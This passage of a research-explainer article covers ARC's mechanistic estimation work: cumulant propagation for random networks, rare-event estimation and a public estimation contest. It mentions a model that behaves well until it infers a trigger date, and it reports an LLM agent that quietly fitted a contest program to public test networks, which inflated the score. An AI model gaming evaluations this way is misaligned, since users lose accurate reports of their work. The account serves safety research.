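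Both methods may choose the numbers to check at random, but only the sampler projects the 1,000 results onto the other billion numbers. Winer admits that a mechanistic estimator could perform terribly if its starting presumptions were wrong. Mathematicians have proved that the two scores are equally common in the long run, but they have not proved independence. ARC is betting that if independence failed, someone could point out why, and that the estimator could use the explanation to correct itself.

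Without a definition, nobody can strictly prove or refute the MSP, and even ARC's own work includes borderline cases. For two activation functions other than ReLU, Wu and colleagues evaluated some one-dimensional integrals by computing the function at 100 chosen points. They concede that this is arguably not mechanistic and leave the question for later.

### Why there should always be a reason

The MSP grew out of earlier work on heuristic arguments, the kind that lead mathematicians to believe things they can't prove. These arguments start with a rough estimate and revise it step by step. For example, about one number in 13.8 is prime around one million. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But if n is odd, n + 2 is odd as well, which doubles the estimate. Accounting for divisibility by 3 then cuts it by a quarter. Similar corrections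 for all the larger primes bring the estimate to about 0.69%, which agrees well with actual counts.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, asked whether an algorithm could reason like this in general. Such an algorithm, which they called a heuristic estimator, would estimate a quantity from a list of arguments, treating two things as independent until one of the arguments gave a reason not to. Terence Tao had stated the presumption in essentially the same form in 2012. Their main open problem was to find an estimator that accepts all intuitively valid arguments without accepting spurious ones.

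For example, a circuit with three input bits might output 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1 and x2 and x3 are both 1. Each condition holds a quarter of the time, so the presumption of independence gives a 1/16 chance that the circuit outputs 1. The true chance is 1/8 because both conditions use x2. A heuristic argument can correct the estimate by accounting for this overlap.

Two later works looked for conditions that a good heuristic estimator should meet. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, studied conditions for Boolean circuits, such as that the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explored a further one, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. An estimator could meet these sensible conditions and still be too slow or inaccurate to use. Comparing it with sampling,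 given the same amount of computation, tests both speed and accuracy.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is confident that the right arguments exist because of a principle that the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* quotes him as saying that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. Similarly, if a network's average output is far from what a good estimator predicts, something in the weights should explain the gap.

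ARC turned this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which shuffle strings of bits without losing information. A circuit on 30 bits has roughly one million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit is random, each of these has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, the chance that none would is about e^-1024, or less than one in 10^444. ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that accepts every circuit with no such inputs when given the right, reasonably short piece of advice, and that for 99% of random circuits no advice would make the program accept. Raising the 99% to 100% would turn the conjecture into the claim that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

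The principle could hold even though some true statements have no proof of any practical length, because a reason can be much looser than a proof. That looseness also makes the informal version of the principle very hard to test. ARC says it would like to know if the formal version is false, and that it might then lose faith in explaining neural networks and change direction.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) adapted the conjecture from circuits to neural networks and said they were agnostic about whether it is true. They found that very wide random networks behave like random functions only if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on standard normal inputs. An ordinary ReLU fails the second condition because it averages 0.399. The width required may be exponentially large.

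### Random, worst-case and trained networks

How much help an estimator needs depends on where the weights came from. It needs no explanation of random weights, because nobody chose them for a purpose and they almost certainly have no hidden structure. ARC's theorem and most of its successful algorithms cover only random weights.

In the worst case, where someone picks the weights to make the estimator fail, the MSP allows the estimator some advice about the network's structure, no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights' length. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) first attempt at stating this version had a loophole, since the advice could contain the answer. ARC closed it by splitting the network's input into a context and the rest. The advice may depend on the weights but not on the context, and the estimator has to give the average output for contexts drawn at random. Storing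 a single number no longer helps, because each context has its own answer and there are far too many to list.

Trained networks lie between these two cases. Their weights contain a lot of structure, but training adds it step by step, so in principle a second program could run alongside training and write the advice as it goes. In this version of the MSP, that program is allowed at most a constant multiple of the training time. Neyman notes that if it took as long as training, the alignment tax would be 100%, which he calls a small price for avoiding catastrophe, though a developer with a billion-dollar training run might disagree.

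Exploiting a circuit's structure doesn't always save much computation. Suppose that only 10 of a circuit's 100 input bits affect its output, and that the outputs for the 1,024 settings of those bits are as patternless as coin flips. Advice can identify the ten bits, but the estimator still has to run the circuit to find the outputs. If it is limited to 512 runs, it checks half the settings and counts the rest as fifty-fifty. Its mean squared error is about a quarter of a sampler's with 512 random draws. This is why ARC promises only to match sampling in general, although it expects to do far better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

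### How cumulant propagation works

Wu and colleagues estimate a random MLP's expected output with cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022. The algorithm starts with a summary of the input distribution and works out how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input.

The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how pairs of units vary together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and three-way relationships, and fourth-order ones measure properties such as heavy tails. In a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve, or its version in many dimensions), every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

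The inputs in this problem are independent standard normal numbers, so every mean starts at 0, every variance at 1, and all other cumulants at 0. The algorithm then calculates exactly how the first layer's weights change these values. The mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, and its variance follows from the weights and covariances.

The activation function is harder to handle. The simplest useful version of the algorithm tracks cumulants up to the second order and treats every weighted sum as Gaussian. For a ReLU unit whose sum has mean 0 and variance 1, the integrals from earlier give a new mean of 0.399 and a new variance of 0.341. If two such units have a covariance of 0.10 before the ReLU, the algorithm multiplies it by a half for each unit, which leaves 0.025. It then passes the new means, variances and covariances through the next layer's weights, repeats this until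 it reaches the output, and returns the final mean as its estimate.

In the first hidden layer the sums are exactly Gaussian, so the estimate is exact for a network with one hidden layer. In later layers they are only approximately Gaussian. Suppose a unit in the second layer receives the output of one ReLU unit minus the output of another, independent one. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. Treating it as Gaussian gives the second-layer unit an average output of 0.329, but the true average is 0.282. The estimate is about 17% too high because the difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both units are off, and a Gaussian distribution has no such spike. The third-order cumulant is zero because the distribution is symmetric. Including the fourth lowers the estimate to 0.313, and higher-order cumulants would account for more of the gap.

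The method suits wide networks because the central limit theorem makes sums of many terms nearly Gaussian. If the second-layer unit receives 128 such differences instead of one, scaled to keep the same variance, the error from treating their sum as Gaussian falls to about 0.04%. The approximation improves more slowly in the tails. With 128 differences, the true chance that the sum exceeds three standard deviations is about 2% higher than the Gaussian estimate, and the chance that it exceeds five is more than 20% higher. Estimating the probability of rare events therefore requires the higher cumulants, even when the estimate of the average is already accurate.

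These cumulants take a lot of computation. A layer with 256 units has 256³, or nearly 17 million, third-order cumulants, although many are duplicates. The algorithm therefore sets a maximum order K and drops most higher-order cumulants. On random networks of width n, the mean squared error is then proportional to 1/n^K, so at width 256 each extra order should eventually cut the error by a factor of about 256.

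Wu and colleagues had to make two adjustments to get this result. Cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once are much larger than the others. For example, the variance of one unit stays about the same size as the network gets wider, but the covariance between two different units shrinks. An approximation that is harmless for covariances can therefore leave an error in the variances that persists however wide the network is. The researchers handled the repeated terms separately and, when K is odd, also tracked one summary number from the next order up. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width and the algorithm performed worse than sampling.

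They also found a way to factorise the highest-order cumulants, storing them as combinations of smaller tables. From the third order up, this makes the algorithm about n times faster without changing its answer, and most of the algorithm's advantage over sampling comes from this speedup.

### The theorem and the measurements

For a network of width n, one run takes about n² operations per layer. Sampling therefore needs about n²/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the factorised algorithm needs only about n/ε², so its advantage grows in proportion to the width.

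The proof holds for networks of any fixed depth, with standard normal inputs and independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n, where n is the width. The target error must be at most about 1/n², but it can't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. At width 256, an error of 1/n² is roughly what sampling achieves with 65,000 draws. The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, though the researchers expect further work to extend the proof. Like the average-case MSP, the theorem covers average performance over random weights. It also leaves out constant factors, so it gives no guarantee at any particular width.

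The researchers tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with widths of 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They got their reference answers by running each network on about 17 billion samples. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was usually between 10 and 100, and the advantage held across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. A more sophisticated sampling method, which spreads its points evenly instead of drawing them at random, beat ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, so a weak baseline alone doesn't explain ARC's gain.

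When it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order, the method began to do worse than sampling at eight hidden layers. It also did badly on narrow networks, especially deep ones, where adding higher orders sometimes made the estimate worse. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest order tracked. At the fourth order, doubling the depth would multiply the error by 16, whereas the error from sampling doesn't depend on depth. At any fixed depth, the method still does better than sampling if the network is wide enough. But the researchers don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when depth keeps increasing, or when the width stays fixed and the target error goes to zero.

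All these comparisons count arithmetic operations and assume efficient code for symmetric tables, which nobody has written yet. In running time on B200 graphics processors, the algorithm still beat sampling with two hidden layers, but it generally did worse than the operation counts suggest. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm often does worse than sampling by this measure. The researchers attribute this to slow Python code that handles a small share of the operations, which is plausible and should be fixable. Until someone fixes it, a developer has no practical reason to switch from sampling, even for this artificial problem.

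Wu and colleagues trace the line of work behind covariance propagation to Frey and Hinton in 1999, and credit Fischer and colleagues with using a very similar approach in 2022 to train small models on handwritten digits. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) extended the method to cumulants of any order and analysed how the error shrinks as networks get wider. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on its algorithms.

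### Rare outputs, and a first attempt at training

Estimating the probability of rare events matters more for safety than estimating the average output. To test this, Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that it outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected output a small probability. They gave cumulant propagation about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take. With that budget, sampling is useless for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695, since guessing zero is more accurate. Cumulant propagation with third-order cumulants had a relative error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, or around two in a million. It remained more accurate than all the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller, beyond which no method did much better than guessing zero.

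One alternative method used samples to estimate only the mean and variance of the last unit's input, then assumed that the input followed a bell curve. Most of its error came from ignoring the higher cumulants, as the calculation with 128 pairs would suggest. A second method also used samples to estimate the third cumulant. It was more accurate than the first but less accurate than cumulant propagation, so cumulant propagation also estimates the cumulants themselves more accurately than sampling does.

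This is the most encouraging part of the paper, but its reach is limited. The method failed for probabilities of around one in a hundred million, which is far more likely than the 10^-18 event in the earlier example. That example was easy because someone had already discovered the three independent conditions. The experiment had no such structure, and its "rare event" was just a random sum taking an extreme value. A catastrophic output from a trained model would probably have a specific cause in its weights. That cause may be much harder to find, but the output's probability may be easier to estimate once someone has found it.

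Stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training method, runs the model on a batch of samples, measures the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If a disastrous event never appears in a batch, training does nothing to prevent it. An estimator that works from the weights could still assign the event a probability, and training could then reduce that probability.

In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues trained two "student" networks with layers of width 8 to copy a random "teacher" network with four hidden layers of width 16. One student learned from batches of 36 samples. The other used no samples and learned from the covariance version of cumulant propagation, with about the same amount of computing per step. After 256 steps, cumulant propagation had worked well but slightly less efficiently than training on samples.

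This may be because the estimator has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as soon as it starts to learn. The type of error may also matter. A batch of samples gives a noisy estimate that is right on average, so the noise tends to cancel over many steps. Cumulant propagation has no noise but some bias, which can build up if it stays in the same direction. The experiment shows that gradient descent can use these estimates, but it included no rare events, so it didn't test whether the estimates help in the cases they are wanted for.

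The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the result for random networks is part of the base case. The inductive step would update the estimator's advice each time training changes the weights, so that the estimate stays accurate. ARC expects this step to be much harder. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants, which the current algorithm would drop, may matter more than all the low-order ones. ARC has started to study small trained networks, but it has no general inductive step.

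### Products of random functions

ARC has also applied the MSP to problems that don't involve neural networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* considers functions of the form

M(x) = F(c1, x) × F(c2, x) × ... × F(ck, x),

where the parameters c1 to ck are random, and asks for the average over x. If every factor is either 0 or 1, the product is 1 only when all k conditions hold, so this is the rare-event example again with conditions that may not be independent.

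One case, which concerns halfspaces, is to estimate what fraction of all points lie on the positive side of every one of k random directions. This is also the chance that all k units in a one-layer ReLU network are active at once. For two directions at right angles the fraction is 1/4, as it would be for independent events. For two directions 60 degrees apart it is 1/3, because a point on the positive side of one is more likely to be on the positive side of the other. For 20 random directions it averages about one in a million, and there are 190 pairs of directions to keep track of, as well as all the larger groups.

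ARC's method multiplies in one factor at a time. Each multiplication makes the exact function more complicated, so the algorithm replaces it with a simpler approximation before continuing. ARC calls this deduction–projection. Cumulant propagation follows the same pattern, but handles one layer at a time instead of one factor. The difficult part is choosing what to discard. The algorithm does this before using the remaining factors, but it can use the distribution they come from to identify which features of the current function are likely to affect the final average, and keep only those.

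Similar methods estimate the number of ways to satisfy a random logical formula with three variables in each clause, and the permanent of a random table of zeros and ones. A permanent is a sum of products that is hard to compute exactly. ARC reports that its algorithms roughly match or beat sampling on the first two problems, up to logarithmic factors, but lag further behind on permanents. It released these results as internal notes instead of a finished paper, so they have had less scrutiny than the MLP theorem.

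The extension makes it less likely that the MLP result is a fluke of one architecture. But the methods depend on the random functions having a lot of symmetry, and a trained network generally has much less. One of the notes covers a problem that is only partly random, in which an adversary can choose the sizes of certain coefficients as long as their signs stay random.

### Explanations that people don't have to read

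Most researchers in mechanistic interpretability want explanations that people can understand. They might identify a group of neurons that responds to a particular concept, or trace the steps by which a model adds two numbers. A partial explanation can still be useful to them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants an explanation that an algorithm can use, even if it is as large and unreadable as the network. The explanation has to cover everything that affects the estimate, because an omitted mechanism might be the one that causes a catastrophe. For the same reason, ARC doesn't want to rely on convenient assumptions that interpretability researchers often make, such as that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. It doubts that people will always be able to understand the structures that matter for safety.

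In his talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton discussed the MSP as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability that is directly tied to practical value. Under this definition, researchers understand a network's behaviour when they can predict it from the weights at least as well as they could by sampling. This test is stricter than asking whether an explanation sounds right, because a persuasive explanation that predicts nothing would fail it.

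A developer couldn't audit such an explanation by reading it, but could check the estimator's predictions against sampling for events common enough to appear in the samples, perhaps down to one in a billion if it could run enough of them. For rarer events, it would have to rely on a theorem or hope that the estimator stays accurate.

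## Testing the theory on small models and in open contests

ARC tried to estimate rare outputs of small language models in 2024, before it had any theorem about random networks. Black-box methods did better than ARC's own, so it went back to simpler networks. In May 2026 it opened a public contest on one of the simplest versions of the problem, with $150,000 in prizes.

The kinds of test network have different strengths and drawbacks. Random networks contain no mechanism that anyone designed, so a method that fails on them can't handle even ordinary disorder, but one that succeeds may still be unable to find a deliberate trick. Tiny trained networks do contain structure and are small enough for researchers to check an explanation in detail. Language models are the closest to what developers use, but it is hard to tell why an estimate is wrong.

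### Rare tokens in small language models

In *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton describes the 2024 experiments he ran with Gabe Wu, then a visitor at ARC, and others. The models were transformers, the architecture behind modern chatbots, with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. The inputs were strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn independently of one another, so they weren't meaningful text. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, the researchers picked an arbitrary token, such as "tree", and asked how often the model would rank it as the most likely next token.

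The researchers chose tokens that the model ranked first on fewer than one in 100,000 inputs but more than about one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually find nothing. To get reference answers, they ran the model about a billion times, and even then the rarest tokens ranked first only a handful of times. They judged each estimate by its ratio to the true probability, because a guess of zero would look almost perfect if judged only by the difference.

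ARC compared five methods. Two were simple baselines, ordinary sampling and fitting a bell curve to the model's internal scores and reading off the tail. ARC's best white-box method, quadratic logit decomposition, split the activations in the last hidden layer into two parts and recombined them. A thousand runs give a thousand of each part and so a million combinations, which a sorting trick can check without going through each one. The method assumes that the two parts are independent.

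The other two methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the rare event more common, then weights each input to correct for the change. An input that is 50 times as likely under the altered distribution counts for one-fiftieth as much. One method raised the probability of tokens that pushed the model towards "tree". The other changed an input step by step, using gradients to pick promising substitutions. Both could go wrong by concentrating on a narrow group of inputs and missing the rest.

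Importance sampling was the most accurate, ARC's decomposition came in the middle, and the two baselines were worst. Accuracy varied a great deal between input distributions. The "white-box" and "black-box" labels are imprecise, because the importance samplers used gradients, which depend on the model's internals, while ARC's method used only the last layer. The experiment therefore compared five algorithms and didn't settle whether a method that made better use of the weights could be more accurate than importance sampling.

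Hilton still expects white-box methods to win eventually because of cases such as a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. An importance sampler would have to produce documents that lead the model to that inference, and a capable model might detect the altered dates. If three neurons each respond to one detail, such as the president's name, an estimator could work out from the weights what happens when all three fire, even if nobody can write a document that makes them fire. This is a good reason to keep looking for such an estimator, but the 2024 experiments didn't test the idea, since nobody had put a trigger of this kind in those models.

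### Going back to networks with no structure

After 2024, ARC moved to one-layer networks and then to the random MLPs of Wu and colleagues' theorem. Its researchers think a trained network contains all the mess of a random one, with structure on top. In their view, interpretability studies often explain part of a behaviour and have to leave the rest as complicated detail, so nobody can be sure the important part was explained. They would rather understand the mess first. They suspect that good algorithms for random networks exist and that few people have looked for them. If they are wrong about that, they want to find out soon and give up.

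ARC has also studied trained networks directly. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers that it had trained on simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters each, while GPT-3, now an old model, had 175 billion. ARC believed it more or less fully understood a 32-parameter network that does the second-largest task for lists of three numbers, but it had failed to fully understand a 432-parameter network that does it for lists of ten. Christiano acknowledged in 2026 that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

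AlgZoo is the more relevant test for safety, since developers only deploy trained networks. But it would make an awkward contest, because entrants who know how the organisers train the networks can train a large predictor on thousands of examples and beat a mechanistic method without explaining anything. ARC gave this as a reason for starting the contest with random weights.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

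The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest in which entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each unit in the last layer for standard normal inputs. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, handles the entries and grading.

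| Round (2026) | Width and hidden layers | Operations allowed per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May | 256 wide, 8 layers | 6.8 × 10^10 | None |
| Phase 1, 18 June to 31 July | 256 wide, 32 layers | 2.72 × 10^11 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, closes 17 October | 1,024 wide, 16 layers | 2.2 × 10^12 | $100,000 |

Each budget allows about 65,000 ordinary runs of that round's network, though the budgets look very different. The reference answers come from around a billion runs, about 15,000 times as many.

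The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget used, and lower is better. An entry with an error of 4 × 10^-7 that uses half its budget scores 2 × 10^-7. Any fraction below 10% counts as 10%, so that an inaccurate program can't win by using very little of its budget. An ordinary sampler gains nothing by taking fewer samples, because halving the samples doubles the error. In Phase 1 it scored about 6.5 × 10^-7 however many samples it took, as long as it used at least 10% of its budget.

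AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists Phase 1 prizes of $40,000 for the three best scores and $10,000 for the best algorithmic contribution. The Phase 2 prizes are twice as large. Across both phases, $120,000 of the $150,000 is awarded on scores alone and could all go to sampling methods. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awards the other $30,000 at its discretion. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), it is looking for mechanistic ideas and is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

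### Sampling did best when the networks got deeper

In the warm-up, the best entries appeared to be variants of ARC's own third-order cumulant propagation, combined with small learned networks that corrected its estimates. ARC then made the networks being analyzed four times deeper, expecting this to help entrants whose mechanistic analysis went beyond basic cumulant propagation. But the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

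Most of what is public about those methods comes from the participants. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) summarises their write-ups. Its author, a security engineer who finished 133rd of 311 in the contest, compiled it with the help of a language model. The survey covers only what people chose to publish, and the score prizes give the leaders a reason not to share their methods.

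These networks have no bias terms, so doubling the input exactly doubles the output. One popular method used this symmetry to sample only the input's direction. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random inputs with a fixed set of directions spread very evenly over a sphere, and scored 4.2 times better than the ordinary sampler. According to jamesrahenry, four teams built a complete set of 66,048 such directions, and one of them proved that in an idealised version of these networks, no fixed set of that size with positive weights can be more than about 0.02% better.

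This method uses the same directions for every network, so it gets almost no information from the weights except by running the network. It suits random networks particularly well because their weights favour no direction in advance. A trained network may respond to a few special directions that an evenly spread set would miss, and real inputs such as text don't come from a bell curve.

The purely mechanistic entries performed poorly on deep networks. One team ran ARC's published algorithm and found that moving from second-order to third-order cumulants cut the error 46-fold in 4-layer networks but only 1.3-fold in 32-layer ones. Fourth-order cumulants needed 122 gigabytes of memory at 32 layers. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, a write-up of one of the mechanistic entries, reports an error of 5.89 × 10^-6, about nine times that of an ordinary sampler using the full budget,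 though the entry used only 17% of it.

A team called Puffi made some progress by summarising the fourth-order cumulants in a compressed form. jamesrahenry reports that this cut the error at 32 layers by 77% compared with ARC's third-order method, using a tiny fraction of the computation that the full fourth order needs. It was still about eight times worse than sampling with evenly spread directions. Puffi did better by combining the two approaches. It used cumulants to estimate the averages at layer 9, compared them with the sampled averages there, and used the difference to correct the final answer. This reduced its sampler's error by 17.6%. A developer would probably be happy with such a hybrid, since it wants an accurate estimate and has no reason to care whether the method is purely mechanistic. But a hybrid still relies on sampling, and ARC worries about behaviour that never turns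 up in a sample.

### How far formulas could have gone

Another participant, trim_qewas, measured the limits of formula-based methods by feeding the true values of internal quantities into a working estimator. With the true means and covariances at every layer, the estimator would have placed about fifth in Phase 1. Adding the true third and fourth moments of each unit would have at best tied it for second place. jamesrahenry concluded that formulas in general lose on networks of this size.

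That conclusion goes too far, because the rankings included entries that AIcrowd later removed. The estimator with all the true values scored about 8.2 × 10^-9. The best score left on the public board in August was 1.8 × 10^-8, so the formulas would now rank first, with an error score about half that of the next entry. Nobody knows how to obtain those true values within the budget, and the practical entries scored far worse. But the contest has not shown that the formulas' ceiling is too low.

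The 1.8 × 10^-8 result belongs to an entrant, ednacob, who had not published a method when jamesrahenry wrote his survey. It is about 35 times better than ordinary sampling and more accurate than the proof about fixed directions seems to allow, so jamesrahenry suspects that ednacob found a way to weight the directions differently for each network. Other participants had tried this. They found that the ideal weights would remove most of the error, but they could calculate those weights only by looking at the true answer, not from anything they could legitimately measure. If ednacob has solved that problem, the best entry in Phase 1 would be a sampler that also uses information from the network's structure.

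AIcrowd had not announced the Phase 1 winners by early October 2026. It was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on new networks when it opened Phase 2, and said only that it would report the results once they were decided. A participant wrote on AIcrowd's forum that the Phase 2 winners are due on 15 November.

### A wider and shallower second phase

AIcrowd says it made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2. If Wu and colleagues' conjecture about depth is right, this should reduce the third-order method's error by a factor of about 512. The budget still allows 65,000 samples.

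jamesrahenry reported similar evidence in a reply to keenanpepper's *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, where he compared a simple formula with ordinary sampling at five widths. The formula beat sampling up to about 32 layers in a network 256 units wide, and up to at least 48 layers at a width of 1,024. Phase 1 was therefore close to a tie between the two methods, and Phase 2 is well within the range where formulas should win.

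ARC wants ideas for improving its methods, so it makes sense to hold the contest on networks where they could succeed. But a win for a mechanistic method in Phase 2 would mostly confirm that these methods work on wide, shallow networks, which ARC's theorem already suggested. It would not show that anyone had solved the problem the methods have with deep networks.

Early Phase 2 entries also mix the two approaches. *Complementary errors beat either branch* describes an estimate that is 75% covariance propagation and 25% sampling, which lowered the score on the public networks by about a quarter. The errors of the two parts were almost uncorrelated, so they partly cancelled. If sampling has three times the squared error of covariance propagation, these weights are the best ones, and the blend's expected squared error is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 times that of covariance propagation alone.

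### How the contest can reward the wrong thing

At the launch, the Alignment Research Center warned that the program that counts operations was "definitely hackable", for example by changing the counts held in memory. By August, two entries at the top of the Phase 1 board had scores of 9.5 × 10^-11 and 1.5 × 10^-9. Ordinary sampling would need tens of millions of runs to be that accurate, and the budget allows 65,000. AIcrowd removed both entries in its final public rescore. According to jamesrahenry, nobody has explained publicly how they worked.

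He also reports a smaller exploit, found by a participant called mliston. For matrices of a certain shape, the counter included the multiplications in one kind of matrix operation but not the additions, which roughly doubled the budget. mliston used the bug in a high-scoring entry, then disclosed it and declared the score invalid.

Even when nobody cheats, scores depend on how the contest counts operations. When AIcrowd began counting double-precision arithmetic at twice the rate of single precision, the score in *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* went from 9.97 × 10^-7 to 1.77 × 10^-6, although the algorithm had not changed. In Phase 2, AIcrowd requires entrants to do all their arithmetic through its operation counter and bans compiled code and parallel threads. These rules should make comparisons fairer, but they don't ensure that an algorithm is fast on real hardware, where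 ARC's own method often did worse than sampling despite using fewer operations.

Entrants can also tune a program to the networks AIcrowd uses for the public score. In Phase 1, AIcrowd tested each entry on 50 public networks and 50 private ones. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used exactly the same number of operations on every private network but different numbers on the public ones, which is very unlikely by chance. The prizes depend on a fresh set of networks, so this kind of tuning should fail.

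Testing on fresh networks won't expose tricks that work on every random network but on no other kind. jamesrahenry describes how multiplying one formula's answer by roughly 0.992 improves its score about threefold. Participants found this number by trial and error, and nobody can derive it. It could reflect something real that the theory has missed, or only a feature of 32-layer networks with weights of a particular size. In either case, there is no reason to expect the same constant to work on trained networks.

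ARC's reason for avoiding trained networks also applied to random ones. keenanpepper generated about 500,000 random networks and trained a model on them to predict the averages. The entry used no samples, but it scored about three times worse than ordinary sampling. jamesrahenry reports that the attention mechanism at the centre of the entry's design used 61% of the computing and contributed nothing, which keenanpepper discovered by deleting it. A leaderboard wouldn't show this, because it scores only the whole program.

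### Entries written by language models

ARC encouraged contestants to use large language models (LLMs), partly to see whether LLMs can make progress on its research once it has expressed a problem as a number to improve. ARC was unsure whether it could learn anything general from entries written mostly by LLMs, but thought the experiment worthwhile.

The participants used LLM agents heavily. jamesrahenry says that in nearly all the late write-ups, the authors disclosed that agents had largely run the experiments while a person directed and checked them. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* says that Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the documents. Another entrant, andrei_bulzan, produced an 82-page report and a competitive score without editing any code by hand.

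The agents sometimes cheated their users. One participant noticed a sudden improvement in the score and asked a second model to investigate. The second model found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the program to the public test networks. The participant then banned the agents from evaluating their work on agent-generated test cases.

Heavy use of the same few models also makes agreement between teams less convincing. Several teams may arrive at the same set of directions because the mathematics leads to them, or because they all asked similar questions of similar models. jamesrahenry reports that andrei_bulzan raised this possibility too.

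For the algorithmic prize, the Alignment Research Center asks entrants to say how much of their code and text came from an LLM, and to label any explanation they haven't checked as guesswork. It accepts LLM-written code if people can work out what it does. This is a sensible rule for a group that wants ideas, but it leaves five full-time researchers with a lot to read. jamesrahenry's survey covers 67 discussion topics from Phase 1 alone.

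The contest has at least brought ARC much more help than it could hire. Over 300 entrants worked on a problem that few people had studied before, and some published proofs, datasets and long lists of ideas that failed. Prize winners must release their code under an open-source licence, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, so a developer could try the winning programs without ARC's help. For now, though, those programs would be useful only on random networks.

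### Academic visitors and frontier developers

ARC has an easier time working with academics than with developers. It usually hires by inviting someone to be a visiting researcher for ten weeks, then offering a permanent job if both sides are happy. Mike Winer, who helped develop the current theory, was a physics postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton while affiliated with ARC. He invited another physicist, eregis, and ARC gave eregis small projects suited to a background in statistical physics. The daily work involved arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard, which academics can do without access to a frontier model.

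ARC also shares its office building with 15 to 20 other safety organisations, including Redwood Research, so its staff regularly meet people who do more applied work. But ARC's theorists have not publicly reported a joint experiment on a frontier model with a developer or the UK AI Security Institute. Before it became METR, ARC's evaluations team tested what frontier models could do, but it did not use this theory. The theorists seem to have come closest with the 2024 work on million-parameter transformers, where importance sampling beat their method.

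## Finding what still separates the theory from a frontier model

ARC's plan for a frontier model has four steps. Software would watch the training run and record structure as it forms in the weights, then turn that record into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would calculate how often the model would do something catastrophic, and the developer would keep training until that rate was acceptably low. So far, ARC can do only part of the estimation step, and only for untrained networks.

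The networks in the warm-up round of ARC's contest had 8 × 256 × 256 = 524,288 weights, and a trillion-parameter model has about two million times as many. This difference is less of a problem than it looks, because running a larger model also takes more compute. If the compute needed for an estimate grows in proportion to the number of weights, as the compute needed to run the model does, the estimate's share of the total stays the same.

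The estimate becomes a problem if the compute it needs grows faster than the compute needed for training. A complete table of third-order cumulants grows with the cube of a layer's width, but the number of weights grows only with the square. Widening the warm-up network to a trillion weights without adding layers would make the table about 1,400 times larger relative to the network. A method that had added 1% to the small network's compute could then need 14 times as much compute as everything else combined. Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

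A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to analyze. ARC can estimate the average output of a random network with half a million weights, but it hasn't fully explained a trained one with 432.

### Matching sampling is not enough

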